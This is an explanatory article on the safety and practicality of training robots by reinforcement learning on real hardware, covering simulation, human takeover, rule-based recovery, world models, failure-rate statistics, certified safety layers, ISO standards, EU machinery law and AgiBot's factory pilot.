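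The researchers also bent the robot's legs further in the default posture around which it explores, and the real robot failed less often with this posture. The new angles lower the hips by about 19% if the upper and lower leg are equally long. A printed shell protected the body, and foam tiles covered the floor. Smith and colleagues report that the robot fell much less often on the memory-foam mattress than on flat ground, but they do not give the number of falls.

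In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of robot with a world model, a neural network that predicts what happens after an action. One part of the network compresses the sensor readings into a short code. Another predicts the next code from the current one and an action, and a third predicts the reward. The policy trains on predicted sequences of 16 steps, thousands at a time, while a value function estimates the reward beyond them. At 20 actions a second, each sequence covers 0.8 seconds of predicted motion.

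An untrained world model can't make useful predictions, so the robot has to make its first clumsy movements in the real world. The A1 started on its back. It took about 5 minutes to roll over, another 20 to stand up and about an hour in total to walk. Wu and colleagues mark its falls on a graph but give no total. They filtered out rapid motor commands to protect the motors, and moved the robot by hand when it reached the end of the training area.

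The one-hour and 20-minute training times are for different tasks. Smith and colleagues' robot had a ready-made reset controller and narrow joint limits, but Wu and colleagues' robot also had to learn to get up. When Wu and colleagues tested ordinary SAC, it learned to roll the robot over but not to stand, and they had to free the robot's locked legs. Their graph shows a single training run, so it is weak evidence that a robot needs a world model, especially since Smith and colleagues succeeded with a variant of SAC.

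Robot arms took longer to learn. A UR5 arm that learned from camera images to move balls from one bin to another hardly improved in the first two hours, and reached 2.5 balls a minute after 8 hours. The first two hours were fairly harmless because the arm moved in fixed increments in and above the bins, and could move up or down only while it held a ball.

More recent robots that learn from scratch have not clearly beaten these times. The Open Ant took up to about an hour to learn to walk. Starting from scratch is also less realistic, according to As and colleagues, because the unsafe and wasteful exploration could be done in a simulator. Their ten-minute grasping result starts with a policy already trained in simulation.

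### Why engineers vary the physics in a simulator

With domain randomisation, the software draws a list ξ of physical properties, such as friction and motor strength, before each simulated attempt. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π, ξ)]

where J is the expected sum of rewards in the world that ξ describes, and E averages over the draws.

Varying the friction in simulation can change the gait a robot learns. A foot that carries a load N slips when its horizontal push exceeds μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If every simulated floor has a μ of 0.8, a gait that pushes with a force of half the load never slips, so training does not favour a gentler push. If μ varies evenly between 0.2 and 1, the same gait slips on about 38% of the floors, so a gentler one earns more reward.

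A policy that scores well on average can still fail in rare conditions. If only 1% of the simulated floors are slippery, a fast gait that falls on every slippery one may score better than a slow gait that never falls. Engineers therefore have to choose how often difficult conditions appear, as well as how difficult they are.

Figure AI used this approach for its Figure 02 humanoid. The company's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties produced years of walking experience in a few hours. Figure installed the resulting policy on ten physical robots without further tuning. A fast torque controller on each robot corrects for errors in how the simulation models the motors. The company gives no failure rates and acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these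 simulated robots".

### When the simulator was wrong

A robot with a policy transferred from simulation may walk normally until it reaches a surface the simulator did not cover, so people nearby get little warning of a fall.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) tested the effect of varying friction during training by having a robot walk on a wet vinyl sheet that imitated ice. The robot fell in 3 of 10 forward trials with a policy trained without varied friction, and in none of 10 with a policy trained with it. The result is only suggestive, because if the robot were equally likely to fall with either policy, all three falls would still have come with the first about one time in ten. When it walked backwards, the robot slipped with both policies.

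The number of simulated robots also matters. In an experiment with the Go1 quadruped, As and colleagues trained one policy on 128 varied simulated copies of the robot and another on 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained on 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward. A policy can therefore score well in simulation even when it has trained on too few variations for the real robot.

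Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, suggest that a robot arm should start weak in a new place and gain strength as it proves safe. After each round of trials, the software sets the largest permitted torque to

T = D / p′

where D is the amount of expected damage that the designers accept and p′ is a cautious estimate of how often the next policy will break a safety rule. The estimate adds a margin to the measured rate, because both the policy and the torque limit are about to change.

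Suppose D is 2, with torque in newton-metres. Before the first trial, p′ could be 1, so the torque limit has to stay below 2 newton-metres. If the arm then breaks the rule 10% of the time and the margin adds another 10 percentage points, p′ falls to 0.2 and the limit rises to 10 newton-metres. The arm may still behave erratically at first, but with less force.

The method assumes that the worst possible damage grows in proportion to torque, and it limits only the average damage. It also suits arms better than legged robots, which need torque to stand.

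If engineers let the robot continue learning after the transfer, its performance may drop. On the Go1 and the race car, As and colleagues reduced this drop by running the simulator-trained policy for five attempts before making any updates, which gave the learner real experience to start from. Recordings from previous training runs helped on all three of their robots. A laboratory that trains the same skill repeatedly can therefore shorten the early stage of each new run, but people still had to reset these robots between attempts.

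### Training with a person ready to take over

Some tasks are hard to simulate and hard to discover by chance. An arm that has to insert a plug may get no reward until the plug is all the way in, and random movements seldom achieve that. HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, gives the learner human help throughout its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a comparison for their own method and describe the loop:

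1. A person demonstrates the task, 20 times in this comparison, and the software stores the movements.
2. The robot attempts the task itself, with the policy choosing each small movement.
3. An operator watches, and takes over by remote control if the arm gets stuck or heads for danger.
4. The software adds the corrected movements to its stored experience and trains the policy on them along with the robot's own attempts.

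Liu and colleagues tested six tasks, including inserting a USB plug, hanging up a spoon and pulling open a drawer. With HIL-SERL, the arms needed 6 to 70 minutes of training per task to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts. SERL, the same kind of learner without the takeovers, also had 20 demonstrations but did far worse after similar training times.

Takeovers limit how long a mistake lasts, but the policy still explores and can start a bad movement. They are safer than manual resets in one way, because an operator with a remote control can stay out of the arm's reach.

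HIL-SERL needs an operator's constant attention. The six training sessions add up to almost four hours, and the operator has to watch all of it because nobody knows when the arm will need help. Liu and colleagues mention fatigue, uneven reaction times and the cost of labour. It is also hard for one operator to supervise several arms this way, because two arms that get into trouble at the same moment need two operators. One operator looked after the seven arms in the QT-Opt project, but there software limits and bins prevented most accidents.

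### Rules in place of the supervisor

Liu and colleagues' own method, AutoSERL (July 2026), replaces operator takeovers with geometric rules and a recording of one demonstration. They first worked out that operators intervene when the policy's movements shrink until the arm only oscillates around one spot, when errors in the value function keep driving the arm away from the target, when it is about to hit an obstacle, or when it is stuck against the object it is supposed to handle.

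The first rule keeps the arm near the demonstrated path. The software compares the gripper's position with a short section of the path, which moves forward by one recorded point at each step. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point of that section, the software guides it to within 5 millimetres of that point. It doesn't do this if the direction to the point is more than 90 degrees from the path's forward direction, because the arm would then move back over ground it has covered. Because the person avoided obstacles in the demonstration, the rule also tends to keep the arm clear of them.

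A second rule deals with jams. If the arm is close to the object and has advanced less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps, the software moves it back to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that leads to stable contact. Under a third rule, the software switches off the other two once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes to 50 successes in 50 attempts | HIL-SERL, minutes to the same result | SERL's successes after AutoSERL's training time |
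|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 | 20 of 50 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 of 50 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 of 50 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 of 50 |

AutoSERL was faster than HIL-SERL on three tasks, equally fast on two and slower on one. The comparison depends partly on the human operator's skill and attention. The objects also started in the same position every time. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

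The rules did more than make the robot copy the demonstration. On the plug task, the trained policy needed 54 steps, while the person's recording took 99. The researchers had to turn the rules off eventually. When they left them on in the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the software mistook small, careful movements for a jam. Removing only the rule for jams made AutoSERL worse than SERL, since the first rule could steer the arm into awkward positions where it got stuck.

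Between interventions, the arm still explores. On the plug task, a step can be up to 1 centimetre along each axis, so the plug may stray somewhat more than 2 centimetres from the path before the first rule applies. The software also limited sideways movement to 3 centimetres from the starting position. The arm's erratic movements are therefore confined to a small space, where they can jam a plug or scrape a socket but are unlikely to knock a cup off the table.

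AutoSERL also still needs people. Someone has to give the demonstration and choose the two points between which the software replays it, and the reward for success relied on manual annotation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single recording cannot show the arm how to recover from many kinds of failure. A dropped spoon, for example, lies far from the demonstrated path.

### Large pretrained models and imagined collisions

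A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train it on recorded demonstrations, so a robot it controls can often attempt a task without random practice. Reinforcement learning can then improve on the demonstrations. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this on real robots with its model π*0.6 (2025), using a mixture of demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and periods when a person took control. The robot starts practice with some competence, but its mistakes still affect real objects.

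*SafeDojo* (2026) moves that practice into a world model. Its researchers adapted a video generator so that it predicts future camera images from a robot's actions. For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 different action sequences and the generator produces a video of each. One network scores progress on the task. Another estimates the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle at each step, and the software averages the 16 highest of these estimates into a contact cost. Each sequence then receives the score

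A = Aᵣ − η A꜀

where Aᵣ and A꜀ measure how far its reward and its contact cost lie above the group average, in standard deviations. The policy shifts towards sequences with high scores.

Suppose a shortcut earns one standard deviation more reward than average but has a contact cost two standard deviations above average. With η at 0.2, its score is 0.6 and the policy learns to take it. Raising η to 0.6 lowers the score to −0.2, and the policy learns to avoid it. The software adjusts η during training, just as the constrained methods described earlier adjust the penalty for falls.

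The network that predicts contact needs examples of collisions, and the researchers took all of them from simulation. For each group of four tasks, they used 750 simulated recordings with collisions and 750 without. On the physical arms they collected only collision-free demonstrations, 50 per task, so the untrained network never knocked anything over in the real world. Wu and colleagues' world model, by contrast, had to learn from the A1's own falls.

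The researchers then placed a box in the way of Franka arms and tested each method ten times on each of five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster:

| Method | Completed the task | Completed it without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, the starting model, trained on demonstrations | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS, the starting model with a safety filter | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA, reinforcement learning with a safety limit but no world model | 40% | 36% |
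| WoVR, practice in a world model without a safety limit | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

WoVR completed almost as many tasks as SafeDojo but touched the box in two thirds of its successful attempts. Practice in imagination therefore improves skill whether or not the training limits contact, and the safety limit accounts for much of the difference in collisions. The exact percentages are uncertain because each task had only ten trials.

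The larger simulated tests are less encouraging. Across the 16 tasks with obstacles close to the target, SafeDojo still had a collision in an average of about 27% of attempts per task, compared with 36% for the starting model and 29% for SafeVLA. AEGIS had the fewest collisions, at about 18%, but completed only a third of the tasks. When the obstacles were further away, in positions that had not appeared in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA completed almost the same share of tasks without a collision, just under 50%.

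An arm trained this way does not twitch or flail, but it still bumps into things. The contact network learned only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so training treats brushing against a glass the same as crushing it. Errors in the imagined video can also accumulate over a long task, making later contact predictions less reliable.

### Holding the robot up while it learns

Physical support changes the body so that more of its early attempts succeed. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, compare it to training wheels on a bicycle. They taught a single leg to hop while it was attached to a boom, a pivoting beam that kept it from falling sideways. Its hip followed the rhythm

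α(t) = θ₀ + θ₁ sin(ωt)

with a fixed frequency ω, so the leg had only two numbers to learn, the centre θ₀ and the size θ₁ of its swing. The reward was the average speed, or zero for a potentially damaging movement such as landing on the ankle.

The researchers could map the whole range at three body weights because there were so few settings. The full weight of 600 grams represented a leg that carries its own batteries and electronics.

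| Body weight | Share of settings that earned any reward |
|---|---|
| 415 grams | 46% |
| 505 grams | 25% |
| 600 grams | 20% |

A learner that picks its starting settings at random needs an average of about two tries to find settings that earn a reward at the lowest weight, and five at full weight. If no nearby settings earn a reward, the learner can't tell which way to adjust. At full weight, legs that started outside the rewarding range searched without improving. Successful sessions began at a low weight, ended at full weight, and typically took around ten minutes.

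The support did not remove the most dangerous settings. At all three weights, the leg hopped fastest close to a sharp boundary, beyond which larger swings made it crash violently. A leg at 415 grams still crashes, though it releases 31% less energy than one at 600 grams when it falls from the same height.

Removing the support can put the robot back in an early stage of learning. The best settings at 415 grams barely earned a reward at 600 grams, so Heim and colleagues added an intermediate weight. Going back to a lighter stage also requires caution, because settings that work well at full weight may be unstable at a lower weight.

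In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm supports a humanoid while it learns. Liu and colleagues point out that such systems often need special hardware and complex coordination between robots. The humanoid's weight is another constraint. If it drops 5 centimetres before its support tightens, and then stops over another 5 centimetres, the average force on the support is twice the humanoid's weight. That is about 60 newtons for a 3-kilogram robot and nearly 1,200 newtons for a 60-kilogram one. Large humanoids are therefore much harder for an arm to catch than small ones, even though they need the support more.

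### What happens on the first day of a new task

A robot can skip the untrained stage on physical hardware only if it starts with a working skill. A person or another system must first have acquired that skill elsewhere, and often has to do so again for a new task.

| Approach | What a new task requires | Erratic motion that remains on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning from scratch | Minutes to hours of new practice | All of it, for a shorter time |
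| Simulation | A simulated version of the task | Sudden failures where the simulator is wrong |
| Demonstrations with human takeover | New demonstrations and an operator for the whole session | Short mistakes that the operator cuts off |
| One demonstration with rules | A new recording and two recovery points | A search close to the recorded path |
| Pretrained model with imagined practice | New demonstrations and examples of collisions | Collisions that the model fails to predict |
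| Physical support | A support that suits the new movement | Most of it, with softer falls |

Moving the early stage into simulation is the best option where it works, because a simulated fall uses only computing time and one trained policy can serve every robot of the same design. Human labour has to be repeated for each task. Making a single recording is little work for a factory that inserts the same plug for a year, but a household robot may face a different cupboard in every home and need a new recording for each.

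A change in lighting can bring the early stage back, even when the robot and the task stay the same. Wu and colleagues trained an XArm to move a soft object between bins, and did so after sunset to keep the lighting constant. When the sun rose and lit the scene strongly, the arm's performance collapsed. It recovered after about five hours of further learning, compared with up to ten hours for the original training.

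## Why training on hardware is hard to use outside the laboratory

A robot that can lose its skill when the sun comes up needs a way to learn again where it works. Training on real robots is nevertheless rare, according to Raffin, because the algorithms can cause dangerous behaviour and heavy wear. The argument that such training will stay in the laboratory has five premises:

- A robot that learns by trial and error fails some of the time.
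- When a physical robot fails, it can cost money or injure someone.
- Engineers can prevent harmful failures only with prior knowledge or physical protection.
- Homes and workplaces offer less of both than a laboratory.
- Approval requires behaviour that somebody can assess in advance, and a robot that is still learning keeps changing its behaviour.

The conclusion follows if all five are true everywhere, but each has exceptions.

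### Failures that harm nothing

A robot needs some attempts to go worse than others in order to learn, but a bad attempt does not have to cause an accident. Most early grasp attempts in the QT-Opt project failed, which meant only that the arm lifted nothing. The need for failure is a problem mainly when failing at the task also damages the robot, as when a legged robot learns to balance.

The harm a failure can do also depends heavily on the robot's size. If the 1.2-kilogram Open Ant drops 8 centimetres, it releases about 1 joule, compared with about 470 for the falling humanoid in the earlier example. The second premise is therefore strong for heavy robots and for any robot that can reach a person, but weak for small robots with no one within reach.

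The third premise is weaker than it sounds because rough knowledge can be enough, as with a map of the arm's table. An engineer who puts up a fence needs to know only how far the arm can reach and throw objects. But a fence does not protect the workpiece or the arm, so the task must be one in which neither breaks easily.

### Some factories are easier than a laboratory

Some limitations of laboratory training matter less in a factory. Ibarz and colleagues write that robots which learned from camera images in relatively constrained laboratories could generally handle only the objects they had trained on, and coped poorly with visual changes. A production line may present the same tablet computer in the same position thousands of times a day. The engineers have drawings of the part, control the lighting, and can keep people out. They often know at least as much about the robot's task and surroundings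 as they would in a laboratory, and can protect people at least as well.

Training on hardware is hard to use in homes. A household has no drawings of its cupboards, and some of its residents have never read safety instructions. Ibarz and colleagues note that measuring success from camera images may require extensive instrumentation around the robot, which few households would accept.

Some shops, hospitals and warehouses are empty at night, so a robot could practise there behind a locked door. This protects people only if the robot has stopped exploring by morning, and it could still damage the stock on the shelves overnight.

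### What an hour of practice costs

Researchers usually report hours and breakages, so cost figures are scarce. The published times still allow a rough estimate of what a business would pay for. The production rate in the table comes from AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese manufacturer whose robots load tablets into test equipment at the electronics company Longcheer.

| Cost | Reported figure | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
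| Resets by hand | 20 to 30 in about 5 hours | Minitaur learning on soft ground |
| Supervision | One operator for almost 4 hours | One arm learning six tasks with HIL-SERL |
| Supervision | One operator for seven arms | QT-Opt, with bins and software limits |
| Maintenance | Three days for about 20 hours of training | D'Kitty |
| Repair | 10 minutes for a broken leg | Open Ant |
| Lost production | Up to 310 tablets for each hour of standstill | AgiBot's robots at Longcheer |

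If an operator costs 40 dollars an hour, supervising the six tasks learned with HIL-SERL costs about 160 dollars, or 26 dollars each. That is negligible for a factory that uses a skill for a year. But if a household robot needed 50 such skills, supervision would cost about 1,300 dollars per home, excluding repairs and any retraining needed after the furniture is moved.

Stopping a production line can cost a factory more than paying the operator. Half an hour of training on the Longcheer line would reduce output by up to 155 tablets. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by training the robot at a copy of the station beside the line, but if the copy differs from the original, the robot's performance may drop again when it moves to the line.

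Physical training is also harder to scale up than simulation, because each additional learner needs its own robot, floor space and maintenance. Raffin lists the inability to train in parallel among the basic difficulties of learning on real hardware. A company with many identical robots can partly overcome this limit by pooling their experience, if the robots do similar work.

### Thirty thousand hours without a failure

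The assessment problem is harder to solve with money. Suppose harmful failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that λ is below a limit L, the test must be long enough that a robot failing at the rate L would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−LT) to 0.05 gives the rule used earlier for injury rates:

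T = ln 20 / L ≈ 3 / L

If L is one failure in 10,000 hours, T is about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years for one robot running day and night. One failure during the test raises T to about 47,400 hours.

One harmful failure in 10,000 hours is not an especially strict limit. A factory with 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, could meet it and still have 20 such failures a year. A robot's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for the robot to have a good chance of passing. A robot with half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of completing the 30,000 hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

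A large fleet makes the test far more practical, since a hundred robots accumulate 30,000 hours in 12.5 days. Their hours count towards one total only if they all run the same policy in conditions like those in which customers will use it. Robots that each keep learning at their own station don't meet this requirement, because their policies diverge.

Learning makes the failure rate hard to estimate, even for a single robot. If the policy changes every night, each version runs for at most 24 hours. Even with no failures in that time, its failure rate could still be as high as one every eight hours, at 95% confidence.

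Safety evidence for an old policy is hard to carry over to a new one, even when the update is small. Suppose that, in any situation, the new policy has a chance of at most ε of choosing a different action from the old one. Over n actions, the chance that the two ever behave differently is at most nε, so the risk of a harmful failure rises by at most that much. A robot that takes 20 actions a second takes 72,000 in an hour. To guarantee an added risk below one in 10,000 per hour, ε would have to be below about 1.4 in a billion, and an update that small would teach the robot almost nothing. The bound is pessimistic, since most changed actions do no harm, but an engineer needs a model or new tests to show that the changed actions are harmless.

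A company could also keep the evidence by testing the whole learning procedure. It would let robots learn from the same starting point in many different rooms, and count complete training sessions instead of hours under one policy. After 300 sessions without harm, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sessions in similar rooms would cause any. Changes to the policy would not invalidate this result, because the policy also changes during the tests. But with 20-minute sessions, the company would need 90,000 of them to reach the same 30,000 hours, and the result would not apply to rooms unlike those tested.

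Freezing the policy after training is simpler because the finished policy needs only one assessment. That assessment does not cover the training itself, so engineers still have to keep the robot away from people while it trains.

### Certifying the limits instead of the learner

The best response to the assessment problem is to leave the policy out of the safety case. Engineers instead certify a fixed safety layer, such as a speed limiter or one of the filters described earlier, that restricts what any policy can make the robot do.

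Engineers can give such a layer a far lower failure rate than anyone could demonstrate by running the robot. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level. At level d, which is common for industrial robots, a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Confirming that by testing would take 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. Instead, engineers calculate the rate from the known reliability of the parts, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults that built-in checks detect. They can do so because the function only compares a measured speed with a limit and stops the robot if the speed is too high. Engineers have no comparable calculation for a neural network that chooses movements.

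The result does not depend on the policy, so it holds however often the policy changes. While the layer works, the learner cannot exceed the limits. If the layer fails, the engineers can assume the worst case, in which the learner immediately commands a harmful movement. The rate of harm from exceeded limits is then no higher than the layer's own rate of dangerous failure. At one dangerous failure per million hours, this upper bound is 100 times lower than the limit in the statistical example.

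For this reasoning to work, the layer has to guarantee that:

- the limits hold for every sequence of commands the learner could send, with the heaviest tool and load;
- everything the robot can do within the limits is acceptable for the people who may be there;
- the learning software cannot change the limits or the measurements on which the layer relies;
- the robot can always reach a safe state, including after a fault in the layer itself.

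The hardest of these to establish is that the robot's behaviour is acceptable whenever it stays within the limits. An arm holding a knife can obey a speed limit and still cut somebody. Engineers therefore have to restrict tools and objects as well as motion, which is feasible at a fixed station but much less so in a kitchen. The failure calculation does not help if they have chosen the wrong limit or overlooked a hazard.

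Commercial arms already have certified safety layers. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the inspection company SGS had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 for use without a fence. According to the company, the arm has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d, and slows down when its sensors detect something approaching. The certificate is outside evidence that a fast arm can have assessed safety functions, but the announcement does not describe a learning system operating under them. Mantis Robotics also presents the technology as a basis for safe humanoids, which is a much larger step because a humanoid may fall when it stops.

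### Risk assessment and validation under ISO 10218

ISO 10218:2025 has one part for industrial robots and another for the applications and cells in which companies install them. It requires a risk assessment, protective measures and validation. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, says its work under the standard includes assessing risks, validating safety functions and evaluating the control systems that carry them out.

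In a risk assessment, engineers define the robot's use and foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. They then remove hazards or reduce the risk until it is acceptable. They have to consider the whole installation, because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a glass panel. During validation, they inspect, measure and test the installed protection to check that it works as the assessment assumed.

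Because a learning robot has no planned path, engineers assess the worst movement that the safety layer allows. They also have to assess the work that training creates, such as entering the cell to pick up a dropped part. They then validate the safety layer. They have to repeat the validation if somebody raises the speed limit because the robot is learning too slowly, but not after policy updates that cannot affect the layer.

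### No finished standard for robots that must balance

Existing safety standards give less guidance to a company that wants to train a legged robot. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

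The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. She said the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. She named falling after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address.

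In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft at stage 30.20, so committee members were still commenting on it. A draft for wider consultation and a final vote normally follow. ISO limits the scope to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and leaves household use to other standards. The published scope does not mention learning. A second part, on installing such robots in a particular application, is still to come. Even if the standard is finished on schedule, it will therefore not provide a recognised way to assess a humanoid that learns to walk in someone's home.

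### The EU's rules for a machine's learning phase

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines on the EU market and for those that a company builds for its own use. It exempts machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A robot that is exempt while it trains in a university laboratory can therefore need a full safety assessment in a factory.

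The Machinery Regulation allows machines that continue to learn, but it prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that can be foreseen, when the machine goes on sale, from the intended evolution of its behaviour. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

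Several more general requirements are hard to meet for a robot in the early stage of learning. Manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing unexpected starts and to preventing anything the machine holds from falling or flying off, which is difficult while an arm is learning to grip. The rules on working conditions include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, but HIL-SERL depends on an operator doing such monitoring. They also include, where relevant, having the machine communicate its planned actions to operators, and a robot that picks its next action at random has no plan to communicate. The Machinery Regulation allows manufacturers to fall short of objectives that the state of the art cannot yet meet, but they must come as close as possible.

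The law is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function itself. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour must be assessed by an outside body. A policy that only chooses movements, with a conventional speed limiter between it and the motors, does not trigger this requirement. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the safety layer fixed.

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that continue to learn after installation, or also those that learned beforehand and no longer change. Under the wider reading, a neural network that detects people would need outside assessment even if it stopped learning before installation.

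The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. Its original text gave 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed the date. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) still used the old date on 5 October 2026.

The main recent amendment came with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. It removes machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the January 2027 date did not change.

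Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that until 2028, manufacturers have no binding rules equivalent to the AI Act's on matters such as data quality and AI-specific cybersecurity. The criticism is fair on those matters, but it understates the Machinery Regulation, whose rules on the learning phase apply from January 2027. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will lack such rules for longer than other products only if the Commission misses its deadline.

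### AgiBot's robots on a tablet production line

The most prominent claim that robots already learn in a working factory comes from AgiBot. In November 2025, the company announced a pilot of what it calls real-world reinforcement learning at Longcheer. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes the pilot as AgiBot's first use of the method on an active line. According to Payne's *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (2025), the company claims more broadly that the project is the first application of real-world reinforcement learning in industrial robotics. AgiBot also says that its robots can learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and that their performance does not then degrade.

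| Date | What AgiBot or officials reported | Learning on the line? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A pilot in which robots learn skills within tens of minutes | Yes, according to AgiBot |
| April 2026 | More than 99% success and over 140 hours of cumulative running | Reinforcement learning mentioned, but not where it took place |
| June 2026 | Eight robots working day and night for six days | Not mentioned |

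The claimed training time is plausible, since HIL-SERL taught comparable tasks about as quickly in the laboratory. That result supports the method, but not the claim that AgiBot's robots learned this way during production. The trade-press articles relay the company's announcement. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many attempts failed during training, how many times a person stepped in, and whether the policy kept changing once production resumed.

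The figures from April 2026 describe how well the robots work, not how they learned. AGIBOT credits simulation-based validation, reinforcement learning and computing on the robot. At 310 tablets an hour, a 99% success rate would still leave about three failed operations an hour. The company says each operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, or at most about 190 operations an hour, so the figure of 310 must involve more than one robot or more than one tablet at a time. It also reports less than 4% downtime, or up to 58 minutes in a day of continuous running.

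Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) adds an official account of the run from 23 to 28 June. It states that the robots placed tablets to within 1 millimetre and sorted good units from bad ones without error. It calls the run a "prototype validation", which suggests a demanding trial more than routine production. It does not say who measured the results, and the city government has an interest in them because it promotes local industry.

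These runs also do not establish that the robots are safe around people, although AgiBot says they work alongside human operators. Eight robots running for six full days accumulate at most 1,152 hours. Even if nobody was hurt and the policy never changed, the rate of harmful failures could still be as high as one in 384 hours, 26 times the limit in the statistical example. AgiBot planned to have 100 robots at work by the third quarter of 2026. With a frozen policy, that fleet could collect the remaining hours needed to test for that limit in under two weeks. If the robots do keep learning at their stations, their policy will keep changing, and AgiBot will have to rely on a safety layer instead.

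### Where training on hardware is already practical

A task suits on-hardware training if a failed attempt costs little, the robot can start again with little help, and a fixed limit protects anyone nearby. Inserting plugs in a fenced cell meets all three conditions because the arm moves a few centimetres, a spare plug is cheap, and the software can pull the arm back for the next attempt. Cramer and colleagues' polishing task nearly meets them too.

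Small walking robots can also be trained outside the laboratory, as long as people keep their faces and fingers away. This is easier when the search for a gait is short. Raffin tuned a trotting gait on the quadruped bert in 45 minutes and a gait for jumping in place in 30, by adjusting a few settings of a rhythmic controller instead of training a whole network. An owner could repeat the tuning after replacing a motor or changing the floor surface.

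Low force makes training safer even where there is no fence. If a light arm's motors are too weak to hurt anyone, this protection does not depend on software. Weak motors also restrict what the arm can learn to do, so this approach suits sorting small parts better than moving furniture.

Without a harness and a closed room, person-sized balancing robots meet none of the conditions. Training them is still appealing, and Unitree is developing a system that would let its humanoids improve themselves, according to Mint's October 2026 report on a talk by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing. The report does not mention whether the robots would practise on customers' premises.

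A manufacturer could avoid having humanoids explore in people's homes by keeping the policy in each home fixed, collecting recordings of its failures, and retraining it in a simulator or a test hall. The robots would then receive the new policy as a software update. But each update would change the behaviour of every robot at once, so the manufacturer would have to test it before release.
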